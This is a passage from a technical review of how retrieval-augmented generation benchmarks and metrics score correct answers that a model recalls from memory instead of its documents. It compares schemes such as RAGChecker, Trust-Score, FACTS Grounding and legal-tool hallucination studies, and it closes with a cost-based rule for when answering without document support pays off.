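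FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark described in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), scores each response as a whole. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. Judge models first disqualify responses that don't fulfil the request, then count a response as accurate only if the document fully supports it. A response can therefore lose all credit for one true addition from memory. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the second version of the benchmark keeps the same prompts and changes only the judge models.

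FACTS Grounding provides little evidence about what models do when documents are insufficient, because its designers chose requests that the supplied document can answer. They also told the prompt writers to avoid questions that need expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. A model therefore has less need to answer from memory on this benchmark than when an ordinary search fails to find the answer.

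### Separating self-knowledge from hallucination

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, check each claim against a reference answer as well as the retrieved passages. If a claim is in the reference but not in the passages, they count it as self-knowledge. If it is in neither, they count it as hallucination. Faithfulness is the share of claims that the passages support. Every claim falls into exactly one of these groups, so

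$$\text{faithfulness} + \text{self-knowledge} + \text{hallucination} = 1$$

The published results are consistent with this. Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten datasets. GPT-4 with keyword search averaged 87.9% for faithfulness, 3.4% for self-knowledge and 8.7% for hallucination, which add up to 100%. The scores for each of the other seven systems also add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

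Their other metrics make it possible to fill in a complete table for that system, as a percentage of all its claims.

| | In the reference answer | Not in the reference answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the passages | 57.6 | 30.3 | 87.9 |
| Not supported | 3.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Total | 61.0 | 39.0 | 100 |

About 28% of GPT-4's unsupported claims (3.4 out of 12.1) matched the reference answer. Across the eight systems, the share ranged from 11% to 28%.

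The true share of correct claims was probably higher, because a reference answer never contains everything that is true. About a third of the claims that the passages supported were missing from the reference, and many of those were presumably true. When a model recalls a true detail that the reference omits, RAGChecker counts it as a hallucination. For example, if the reference for the Stanton question gave only 1862 and the model added that the university received its royal charter in 1952, the addition would count as a hallucination.

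The model may not have recalled a claim that is scored as "self-knowledge", since it could have inferred or guessed it. The metric also does not count recalled facts that happen to appear in the passages.

When GPT-4 received passages from a better retriever, the share of the reference answer that the passages covered rose from 74.0% to 83.5%, and its self-knowledge score fell from 3.4% to 1.4%. GPT-4 may have relied less on memory, but the score would also have fallen if GPT-4 had recalled the same facts, because the new passages supported more of them.

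Ru and colleagues also compared several metrics with the judgments of annotators, who said which answer was more correct in 280 pairs of answers to the same question. The faithfulness score from RAGAS, a toolkit that uses the two-step method above, had a correlation of only 0.08 with those judgments. RAGChecker's own measure of correctness reached 0.50, and the correlation between two annotators was 0.64. The RAGAS score measures support rather than truth, so its low correlation is not necessarily a flaw. All eight systems were also highly faithful by RAGChecker's measure (88–96%), which left little variation to detect. Still, a developer who chose between such systems on groundedness alone would learn little about which one gives correct answers.

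### When the expected answer is a refusal

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) present the Trust-Score metric in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*. Under this metric, the right response to a question that the documents cannot answer is a refusal. They class answering anyway as "over-responsiveness", a type of hallucination, even if the answer is correct.

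They count a question as answerable if the documents entail at least one claim in the reference answer. Trust-Score is the average of three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{Trust-Score} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(F1_{GR} + F1_{AC} + F1_{GC})$$

- $F1_{GR}$ (grounded refusals) measures whether the model answers the answerable questions and refuses the others.
- $F1_{AC}$ (answer correctness) measures how many of the reference claims available in the documents appear in the answer.
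- $F1_{GC}$ (grounded citations) measures whether the cited documents support the statements and whether each citation is needed.

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

Song and colleagues designed the second part to stop models from gaining credit for memory. Suppose a reference answer has four claims and the documents contain two of them. A model that uses only the documents can include at most two, for an ordinary recall of 50%, while one that also remembers the other two can reach 100%. Song and colleagues call this "recall gamification". Their version counts only the two claims in the documents, so both models can score 100%.

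On questions that the documents cannot answer at all, remembering the answer lowers the score. QAMPARI, one of their test sets, has 295 answerable questions and 705 unanswerable ones. Imagine a model that answers all 1,000 correctly, using its memory for the 705. Only 29.5% of its decisions to answer were right by this standard, although it answered every answerable question, so its F1 for answering is

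$$\frac{2 \times 0.295 \times 1}{0.295 + 1} \approx 0.456$$

The all-knowing model never refuses, so its F1 for refusals is 0, and averaging that with its F1 for answering gives an $F1_{GR}$ of 22.8. Song and colleagues report the same score for several real models that answered every question. A model that made up all 705 answers would also score 22.8. The all-knowing model would score no more than 45.6 for answer correctness, because its 705 correct answers from memory count as answers given but earn no credit.

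Trust-Score can therefore rank a cautious model above one that answers many more questions. On ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists, a version of Llama 3 8B that the researchers trained to do well on the metric scored 54.9 while answering 16% of the questions. GPT-4 scored 54.7 while answering 72%. GPT-4 did better on answer correctness (41.3 against 27.4) but worse on refusals. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim et al., 2025) later used correctness, citations and refusals as training rewards.

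Song and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that in many applications, the model is meant to use its memory, with documents only improving the response. They also measured how often models correctly answered questions whose answers the documents did not support. This rate tended to be higher for models that answered more readily, and they treat it as only a partial measure of memory use.

### Missing and misleading support

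*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tests commercial legal research tools and distinguishes answers without a citation from answers with a citation that doesn't support them. A lawyer can see that a citation is missing and look for one, but may rely on a misleading citation.

They first judged whether each response was correct. For the correct ones, *Hallucination-Free?* uses three labels:

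- Grounded: the key claims cite relevant legal documents that support them.
- Ungrounded: the key claims have no citation.
- Misgrounded: the key claims have citations, but the response misreads the source or cites one that doesn't apply.

Stanford's study of AI legal research tools counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). A correct answer from memory therefore counted as a hallucination if it cited an irrelevant case, but not if it cited nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* suggests that such irrelevant citations may be even more harmful than invented cases.

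Magesh and colleagues also use "grounded" differently from most computer science research. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and summarises it accurately, the answer would score high on an ordinary groundedness metric because it follows from the retrieved document. Magesh and colleagues would call the answer misgrounded because a lawyer couldn't use that case to support it.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of queries, Westlaw's tool on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). These figures are dated, and the study behind them appears to have tested older versions of the products, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The rates would be higher under a strict groundedness rule, which would also count any unsupported correct answers as hallucinations.

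### Reporting correctness and support together

Several schemes from 2026 report both whether an answer is correct and whether it has support. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for geographic questions, labels every claim by its source and its correctness. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* instructs models to say "I don't know" when the context is insufficient, and its judge sorts responses into "don't know", correct and wrong. The judge therefore separates correct answers given without sufficient context from wrong ones, although the model should have said "I don't know" in both cases.

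*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of correct answers that lack support, which it calls the ungrounded-correct rate. The benchmark tests assistants that take notes on conversations with a user and later answer questions from those notes. The rate averaged 13.7% for 16 open-weight models and 9.8% for four proprietary ones. Individual models ranged from 4.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 27.4% for Qwen3-4B.

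Grounded accuracy gives credit only for answers that are both correct and supported by the documents. Using this metric can change which model scores higher.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct and supported | Ungrounded-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 46.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.9% | 51.2% | 6.7% |

GPT-OSS gave more correct answers, but Qwen gave more that a user could verify from the notes.

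The conversations in this benchmark are generated, so a model could hardly have learned facts about these users in training. The correct but unsupported answers must mostly come from inference, general knowledge, lucky guesses or errors in judging support. A high ungrounded-correct rate therefore does not by itself show that a model is recalling facts from training.

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) grades an answer by how it was produced rather than by what supports it. The system answers questions by following links in a knowledge graph. An answer gets a weight of 1 if it comes entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies only intermediate results and the model finishes from memory, and 0 if it comes from memory alone. The system records which route it took, so nobody has to infer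 it from the text.

One paper calculates a combined score by multiplying the average weight by the answers' average F1 score. On one question set, GPT-4.1-mini had F1 scores of about 46–48 without access to the graph, but its combined score was 0. The method proposed in the same paper had an average weight of 90.4% and a combined score of 70.5.

Multiplying two averages can mislead, because the product doesn't depend on whether the same answers are both correct and grounded. Suppose a system takes half its answers from the graph, all of them wrong, and half from memory, all of them correct. The average weight and the average F1 are both 0.5, so the combined score is 0.25, even though no answer is both correct and grounded. Grounded accuracy would be 0, because it scores each answer separately.

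### One answer under several schemes

The table shows how these schemes score two versions of the Stanton answer, one with the correct year and one with the invented year. In both, the retrieved page supports only the claim about where Stanton works, and the reference answer is "1862".

| Scheme | "Founded in 1862" | "Founded in 1871" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AIS, applied to the year | Not attributable | Not attributable |
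| FACTS Grounding | Not accurate | Not accurate |
| Trust-Score | Should have refused | Should have refused |
| RAGChecker | Faithfulness 1/2, self-knowledge 1/2 | Faithfulness 1/2, hallucination 1/2 |
| Legal study, no citation for the year | Ungrounded, not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Legal study, citing Stanton's page for the year | Misgrounded, a hallucination | Hallucination |
| Grounded accuracy | No credit, counted as ungrounded-correct | No credit, counted as wrong |

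The schemes in the first four rows cannot distinguish correct recall from invention. The other schemes can, but they require a label for whether the answer is correct. Strict groundedness scores remain useful partly because a live assistant has no reference answers, and these scores require only the answer and its documents.

### What happens when a system blocks unsupported answers

*PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) tested whether a system could use groundedness to filter out wrong answers to questions about machine-learning papers, and found that it didn't work for multiple-choice questions. Such a filter would work if correct answers were nearly always supported by the documents and wrong ones nearly always unsupported.

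The system finds papers in a collection of 27,487, answers the question and cites the page that should contain the evidence. Chauhan then audited each answer with a language model that received only the question, the answer and the text of the cited pages. Its instructions were to treat even a true claim as unsupported if those pages didn't state it. The table gives the results for 41 multiple-choice questions and 26 questions with free-form answers.

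| Question type | Auditor's verdict | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Supported | 25 | 22 (88%) |
| Multiple choice | Unsupported | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Free-form | Supported | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Free-form | Unsupported | 12 | 5 (42%) |

Without the audit's verdicts, the system answered 37 of the 41 multiple-choice questions correctly (90.2%). If it had withheld the 16 unsupported answers, only the 22 correct supported answers would have counted, and accuracy would have fallen to 53.7%. It would have lost 15 correct answers to avoid one error. If a correct answer earns one point and a withheld answer earns none, withholding would raise the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 15 points.

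For the free-form questions, blocking would have removed five correct answers and seven wrong ones, so it would raise the total score if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than 5/7 of a point. But the scoring required an exact match with the reference, and Chauhan notes that it rejected some answers whose content was right. Blocking would therefore probably have removed more than five correct answers.

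The sample is too small to show that unsupported answers are more accurate. One more error among the 16 unsupported answers would have lowered their accuracy to 87.5%, about the same as for the supported ones. Chauhan concludes only that support and correctness were close to independent on this data, and even that is uncertain because there were only four errors in all.

The results also don't show that the 15 answers came from memory, although Chauhan added the audit because the model might remember these papers. Some of the answers may well have had support in the paper that the auditor couldn't see. The model usually saw the whole paper, while the auditor saw only the cited pages, so the model could have read the answer on one page and cited another. The model also received information from images of tables and figures, but the auditor saw only the PDF's extracted text, which sometimes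 omitted equations. And a model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating the other options.

The benchmark scores a blank the same as a wrong answer, so blocking an answer cannot raise the score. Chauhan therefore uses the audit only for reporting, not to withhold answers.

### When overlap scores reward memory

Some metrics compare an answer only with a reference answer, not with the documents. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares meanings using a language model's internal representations. A correct answer from memory can score well on both, while a refusal shares almost nothing with the reference and scores badly.

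Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, found that these scores and groundedness ranked systems in nearly opposite orders. In the LongEval competition, systems answered scientific questions from ten supplied documents, some of them irrelevant. Two systems used Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters. One of these, the corrective system, removed irrelevant passages before answering and unsupported citations afterwards. Michaels and Johnson also ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the full documents. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

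| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Claims supported by any document | Claims supported by cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, ordinary retrieval | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 4, corrective system | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.784 | 0.758 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.559 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.553 | 0.528 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest for similarity to the reference answers, but the judge found support in its cited documents for only 42% of its claims. The corrective system's claims were the best supported, but its answers were less similar to the reference answers than those from ordinary retrieval with the same model. Michaels and Johnson attribute the lower similarity to the system's abstentions, which the similarity scores penalise.

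The difference between the last two columns helps distinguish bad citations from a lack of support. For GPT-5.5, about 14% of claims had support somewhere in the ten documents but not in the ones it cited. Another 44% had no support in any document, and only these could be correct but unsupported in the sense used here. Claude had a similar share of claims without any support (45%), but it rarely cited the wrong document when another document supported the claim.

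Michaels and Johnson conclude from the low scores and from reading some of the answers that the larger models relied mainly on memory. This is plausible, but the scores alone don't prove it. The prompts asked models to combine information across passages, so some unsupported claims may be inferences that the judge rejected. The experiment also changed both the model and the way it received the documents, so it can't show which change lowered the scores. It used only 47 questions and one judge whose accuracy nobody had measured, and the improvement from the corrective system was not statistically significant.

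A developer who optimised for similarity scores such as ROUGE would therefore favour a model that answers from memory when the documents are insufficient, while one who optimised for Trust-Score would favour a model that refuses. Neither kind of score shows how many of the unsupported answers are true.

### When the judge already knows the answer

A language model used as a judge may also rely on its own memory. If it has memorized that the University of Southampton was founded in 1862, it may mark that date as supported even though the page doesn't give it. It would be less likely to make this mistake with 1871, which conflicts with the date it memorized. The error would therefore inflate groundedness scores more for true claims from memory than for invented ones.

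Even a few such errors can badly distort the count of correct but unsupported claims. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims: 80 are supported, 10 are correct but unsupported, and 10 are invented.

| Judge | Groundedness score | True claims counted as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 80% | 10 |
| Accepts 4 unsupported claims because it knows they are true | 84% | 6 |
| Rejects 4 true claims that follow from the documents by inference | 76% | 14 |

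The groundedness score changes by only four points in either direction, but the number of true claims counted as unsupported changes by 40%. An ungrounded-correct rate therefore needs a more accurate judge than an overall groundedness score does.

It is unclear how often judges make this mistake. The nearest evidence comes from *C2-Faith* (2026), which deleted steps from reasoning chains known to be correct, then asked leading models, acting as judges, how complete the remaining reasoning was. The judges consistently overestimated its completeness. They may have filled in the missing steps themselves, as a judge might fill in a missing fact, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

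Several of the judges described above are instructed to ignore outside knowledge, which may help but can't remove that knowledge. In PageRecall, the auditor was the same model that had written the answers, so any fact it recalled when answering was probably also available to it when auditing. Ru and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to check claims from four models, including Llama 3 70B itself, which had the highest faithfulness of the four with both retrievers. Its answers may have stayed closest to the passages, or the checker may have been more likely to accept claims that it would have generated itself.

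Using several judges, as FACTS Grounding does, reduces the effect of one model's preferences. It helps less with well-known facts, because all the judges probably learned them. A better test would give judges the same documents and claims, once with real names and once with invented ones, as Gu and colleagues did for question answering. If a judge accepted more unsupported claims with the real names, its memory would be the likely cause.

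Instructions can also require judges to copy the sentence that supports each claim, as those in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* do. A judge that accepted 1862 from memory would then have no supporting sentence to copy, though it could invent one or copy one that doesn't give the year. A simple program can catch an invented sentence by searching the documents for it, but a person or another model still has to check whether a real sentence supports the claim.

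## Is answering from memory a benefit or a failure of faithfulness?

Researchers disagree about whether a correct answer from memory is a success or a failure when the documents don't contain it, partly because they have different uses in mind. Someone who asks a general assistant for the founding year of the University of Southampton probably just wants the year, but a lawyer who asks about a contract wants to know what the contract says. Researchers also weigh the risks differently. A remembered fact may be wrong, outdated or untrue of the user's own organisation, and the user may assume it came from the documents.

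### The main positions

For Joren and colleagues, the ideal system answers correctly whenever the context and the model's memory together hold enough information, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) introduces a benchmark based on the same principle, with questions about the video game Minecraft. A model may use both sources and should abstain only if together they can't support an answer.

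Song and colleagues treat answering from memory as a failure of faithfulness. Their ideal model relies only on the documents, and they call the ability to supply correct claims that the documents lack "an undesirable trait". Sim and colleagues train models with a reward scheme that gives credit for a refusal, and none for a correct answer, when the documents are insufficient to answer a question. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems with "canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably absent from the document collection, and deducts points for any attempt to answer them, even a correct one.

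*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives three reasons for treating correct but unsupported answers as failures. Users can't check them against the sources, the model's memory may be wrong the next time, and such answers defeat the purpose of a system meant to give traceable answers. In Commey's example, the retrieved document mentions Shakespeare and *Hamlet* but not *Romeo and Juliet*, so the assistant should say it doesn't know who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. A drawback of this rule is that the assistant withholds a fact that hardly anyone would dispute.

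Summarisation researchers are similarly divided. *HALoGEN* (2025) counts a statement in a summary as hallucinated if the source doesn't support it, "even if factually correct". *FaithBench* (2024) has a separate "benign" category for additions that rest on world knowledge, common sense or logic and that readers accept or welcome. Maynez and colleagues also accept such additions and point out that a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game.

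The right rule may depend on the task. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models on five datasets. The prompt forbade outside information for four datasets but invited explanations of technical terms for the fifth, on popular science. When summaries were checked against only the source article, the human ones scored below the models' average only on the popular science set, and their scores recovered once the check allowed outside knowledge. People had more often added context on purpose, while the models had more often made things up. Allowing outside knowledge may therefore be too lenient for models, even though it suits human writers.

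### What the user gains

The main argument for falling back on memory is that users get more correct answers. When the context was insufficient, Joren and colleagues' models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. A system that always abstained in such cases would lose those answers, and the researchers call that approach heavy-handed. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* even calls it a safety requirement for company systems that adding retrieval should not make a model lose answers it already had.

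How much users gain when a model answers from memory depends on the subject. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) removed the documents from a question-answering system and told the model to answer from its own knowledge. This recovered most of the system's correct answers on KILT, a benchmark built on Wikipedia, but almost none on two harder benchmarks. *RARE* (2026) found that retrieval added 7 percentage points to accuracy on general Wikipedia questions and up to 33 points in the domains where the model's memory was weakest, so a failed search does the most damage in those domains.

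Language models' memory is weak on some subjects, including Minecraft. On questions that the document collection could answer, the models Thakur and colleagues tested averaged 24.3% without documents and 68.5% with them.

Strict grounding can also prevent correct answers that the documents do support. Thakur and colleagues tested a small model trained with Song and colleagues' method to refuse unsupported answers. On questions that neither source could answer, it abstained 89.3% of the time, compared with 35.7% before the training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, although the search found the right passage for 91% of them. It must therefore have declined at least 47% of the answerable questions even though it had the right passage in its context. A perfect strict model would have answered those questions, so the flaw is in the training rather than in the strict view.

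Small differences in accuracy between strict and permissive instructions deserve some suspicion. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026), a strict instruction lowered accuracy by 4.5 points under one method of extracting answers and raised it by 3.9 points under another method applied to the same responses. Both differences were statistically significant.

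### The selection problem

The 35–62% figure comes from comparing the answers with an answer key. A live assistant has no key, so it can't keep the correct answers from memory and discard the wrong ones. Its designer can only choose a policy, such as answering from memory whenever the documents fall short. That policy produces wrong answers as well as right ones, and a fair judgment of it has to count both.

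Of Joren and colleagues' 52 hand-labelled questions with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 20 and got 12 right (60%), while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 and got 5 right (19%). A collection of only the correct answers would show successful fallback from both models, but it would leave out the wrong answers, of which Gemini gave about four for every right one.

Whether a policy is worth having also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining is worth nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers without support, answering pays on average when

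$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, answering from memory helps only when the model is right more than half the time. GPT-4o meets that threshold on these questions and Gemini does not. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80% and neither model meets it. The value of $p$ must be estimated on the kind of question the assistant will receive, because accuracy on questions about famous universities is a poor guide to accuracy on questions about small colleges.

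The same reasoning applies to lucky guesses. Thakur and colleagues kept some questions that a model could answer only by assuming that a new item behaves like an old one, for instance that copper tools accept the same enchantment as iron tools. They expect the model to abstain even though the guess may well be right, because neither source establishes the answer.

Models are poor at recognising such cases. Thakur and colleagues took a copy of the Minecraft wiki from March 2025 and asked 27 models about features that appeared on the wiki later. Without documents, the models acknowledged that they lacked the answer only 17.1% of the time. Five retrieved passages raised this to 56.4%, but letting the models request further searches lowered it to 46.4%, with hardly any gain in accuracy on the answerable questions. (Abstention fell with documents in Joren and colleagues' study, where many of the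 documents did contain the answer.)

One of the new features was copper horse armour, which provides 4 armour points. Without documents, Llama 3.3 70B answered 8. Qwen3 32B, given passages about other kinds of armour, replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game". Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as abstention, because the model had no basis for saying that the item didn't exist. Larger models answered the answerable questions more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with how often a model abstained correctly.

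*Why RAGs Hallucinate* uses a similar concern to justify penalising correct answers. It argues that a system that answers a canary correctly will fabricate when it doesn't remember the right answer. The Minecraft results make this plausible, but a correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model always answers or only answers when it knows. Adding a second set of canaries about invented facts could show this, because a model that only answers when it knows would answer the first set and decline the second. *MemoReason* (2026) made a comparison of this kind. Without evidence, its models answered more readily when the facts were real, as a selective model would, but the difference was not statistically significant.

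### Facts that have changed

A model may accurately remember something that is no longer true. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asked models to pick the current medical guideline from a list that also included outdated ones. All the models, including GPT-5, did worse on more recent guidelines, and their training cutoff dates did not fully explain the decline. Less may have been written about the newer guidelines when the models were trained.

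A model sometimes gives a higher probability to an outdated fact even though it has learned the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the former and current holders of posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach, then considered only the changes for which the model had been shown to know the newer name. According to the summary in *ViAdminShift* (2026), the former holder still scored higher in 4.1–10.3% of these cases, and adding one line with the date to the prompt corrected 61–81% of these errors. *ViAdminShift* also cites evidence that models often pick the current answer in a multiple-choice test but give an outdated one when they answer in their own words, as assistants normally do.

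Small models seem to invent answers more often than they recall outdated ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 3,511 samples from each of six open models with 2–9 billion parameters. Its two confabulation categories made up 58–83% of the samples, while "stale recall" made up 0.5–5.4%. The samples were used to train and test a detector, so the shares might be quite different for ordinary questions.

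*HalluLens* (2025) argues that an answer that matches the training data but has since become false should not count as a hallucination. The distinction helps developers, who can fix such an answer with newer information, but the user still receives a wrong answer.

Defenders of memory can reply that documents go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that old passages in question sets drew models towards obsolete answers, and *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns outdated documents that override a model's correct answer. The risk of outdated information is therefore no reason to prefer documents in general. But a document's owner can replace it, and readers can often see its date, whereas a fact recalled from a model's memory comes without one.

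The objection is also weak for facts that never change. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) classify questions by how often their answers change and by whether that frequency depends on circumstances. An assistant could reasonably recall the year a university was founded but look up the name of its vice-chancellor, which may be out of date within months. However, Piryani and colleagues warn that models struggle to decide when they need current information.

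### Private and local facts

Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company offers, and the search misses the leave policy. The model may give the legal minimum or a figure common among employers. That figure could be accurate in general but wrong for this company.

In Commey's example, a user asks whether a software company's Business plan includes single sign-on. The retrieved list mentions only shared workspaces and priority support, but the assistant replies that single sign-on is included, presumably because other companies' business plans often include it. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) makes the same point about the sales term "qualified opportunity". Each firm defines the term differently, and an employee needs to know their own firm's definition.

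The selection problem is especially severe here. The model has probably never seen the company's policy, so it is right only when the company happens to follow the usual practice. The answer also sounds plausible, because it would be right for many other companies.

Joren and colleagues' ideal system would abstain in these cases, as a strict one would, because memory and the documents together don't settle how much leave the company offers. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on 983 cases with company-style documents and found that they frequently answered when the documents lacked the answer, despite explicit rules to refuse. A designer therefore can't count on a model to distinguish questions about private facts, such as the company's rules, from questions about usual practice. A model can still use general knowledge to explain what single sign-on means, as long as it doesn't guess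 whether the plan includes it.

### Failed searches that go unnoticed

When a model answers correctly from memory, the user has no reason to complain, so the developer may not learn that the search failed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which classifies RAG failures, describes a related fault in which the model ignores the retrieved context. It calls this fault "invisible when the parametric answer happens to be correct".

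A simple model shows how much memory can hide. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the search finds enough information, and suppose the system always answers those correctly. If memory gives the right answer to a share $m$ of the rest, overall accuracy is

$$a = r + (1-r)\,m$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.6 and a fault in the search engine reduces $r$ from 0.9 to 0.7. Accuracy falls from 96% to 88%, so a 20-point drop in retrieval shows up as only an 8-point drop in accuracy. On private or very recent facts, where $m$ is close to zero, accuracy would fall by nearly the full 20 points.

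Developers can avoid this problem by measuring the search separately. *RARE* sorts test questions into four groups, by whether the search found all the necessary evidence and whether the model could answer without documents, and reports accuracy for each group. A live system has no list of the necessary evidence, but it could run a sufficiency check like Joren and colleagues' and record every failed check, whatever the assistant tells the user. The objection is therefore a reason to improve monitoring, but it doesn't require the assistant to withhold the answer.

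A correct answer after an incomplete search can come from the retrieved text rather than from memory. In 26 of 34 cases that *From Crawled to Published* examined, the retrieved text contained the answer even though the search had missed at least one of the listed steps.

### Can the user check the answer?

Commey's first reason for the strict rule is that users can't check an unsupported answer against the sources, but they can often check it elsewhere. For example, they can quickly confirm that a university dates from 1862. Checking a suggested answer is usually easier than finding one from scratch, which users have to do when the model abstains.

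This reply works less well for long answers that mix memory with retrieved text. In another of Commey's examples, a user asks about the side effects of aspirin, and the retrieved text supports three of the assistant's four claims. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is true but absent from the text. A reader who confirms the first three may accept the fourth without checking it, and someone who started taking aspirin because of it could suffer the bleeding that the text warns about. Readers rarely opened citations in the trust experiments described earlier, so they are even less likely to search for a source that the assistant hasn't given.

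### Disclosed and undisclosed fallback

An assistant that answers "1862" in its usual format, without comment, is using undisclosed fallback. If it instead replies "The retrieved pages don't give the year, but from general knowledge it is 1862", it has disclosed the fallback. The model may have used its memory in the same way both times. If only the first reply is objectionable, the fault is presenting the answer as though it came from the documents.

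Wallat and colleagues object mainly to misplaced trust, which depends on how the answer is presented. The strict scoring rules penalise the use of memory itself. Song and colleagues define a refusal as a response that contains no claims, so an answer would still fail even if the model disclosed that it came from memory, and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* penalises any attempted answer to a canary.

Telling the user that the pages don't give the year is easier to get right than fully reporting where the answer came from. The system only has to compare the answer with the pages, not find out which source the model used. The words "from general knowledge" are less certain to be accurate, because the model may have guessed.

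*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) describes an assistant that works this way. If the retrieved parts of a privacy policy don't support a reliable answer, the assistant tells the user so. It may also offer definitions, explanations and common practices, clearly marked as not coming from the policy. The developers added this feature after their user study, so the study doesn't show how people respond to the label.

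Another method, Astute RAG, separates the sources from the start. Under its prompts, reproduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), the model first writes a document from memory, or replies "I don't know" if it is unsure. It then combines this document with the retrieved ones and marks each result as coming from memory or from retrieval. The first document's label is reliable because the prompt for that step contains only the question, but the later labels depend on the model keeping track of the sources while it merges the texts.

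The table shows what disclosure does to each objection.

| Objection | After disclosure |
|---|---|
| The user thinks the documents support the answer | Mostly gone, if the user notices the label |
| The user can't check the answer against the documents | Remains, but the user knows to look elsewhere |
| The remembered fact may be wrong | Remains |
| The fact may be out of date | Remains, though a date in the label would help |
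| The usual rule may not apply to this organisation | Remains, unless the answer is worded as a general rule |
| A right answer hides a failed search | Gone for the user; the developer still needs a record |
| The user asked for answers from the documents only | Remains |

The label has to reach whoever acts on the answer. Thakur and colleagues point out that AI agents may not notice when a model denies a question's premise without support, whereas a person who knows that copper horse armour exists would. Similarly, a program that extracts only "1862" from an answer labelled as coming from memory will lose the warning. People may overlook it too, if they pay as little attention to labels as they do to citations.

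Disclosing that an answer came from memory works best for stable public facts when a mistake would do little harm, as with the founding year. It helps much less with a medicine dose, because a wrong dose is dangerous with or without the disclosure. If a lawyer asks what notice period a contract sets, the usual period in such contracts doesn't answer the question, even if the assistant marks it as general knowledge.

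## When should an assistant keep to its documents, and how is that enforced?

An assistant should keep to its documents when the user wants to know what is in them, or when a wrong answer from memory would do far more harm than a right one would do good. Otherwise, letting the model answer from memory when the documents are insufficient can be worthwhile if it is right often enough. Most products have a cruder setting that allows or forbids general knowledge for every question, and at least one of these settings seems to work only by adding an instruction to the prompt.

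### A decision rule

If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and abstaining is worth 0, answering from memory is worth $p - (1-p)c$ on average, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right. The threshold from the previous section then becomes

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a user asks a general help desk how to take a screenshot, and the search misses the right page. A wrong answer wastes about as much of the user's time as a right one saves, so $c$ is 1 and the threshold is 50%. Now suppose a nurse asks a hospital's assistant for a child's dose of a drug, and the search misses the guideline. If a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 99%.

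| | Help desk | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong answer, $c$ | 1 | 99 |
| Threshold for answering | 50% | 99% |
| Average value if the model is right 90% of the time | 0.80 | −9.00 |
| Average value if it is right 98% of the time | 0.96 | −1.00 |

A model that is right 98% of the time is excellent at a help desk but does more harm than good on questions about doses. It is also hard to show that a model is right more than 99% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need about 300 questions answered without an error, because $0.99^{299}$ is about 0.05. It is therefore sensible to forbid a model from answering dose questions from memory, even if it has made no mistakes in a small trial.

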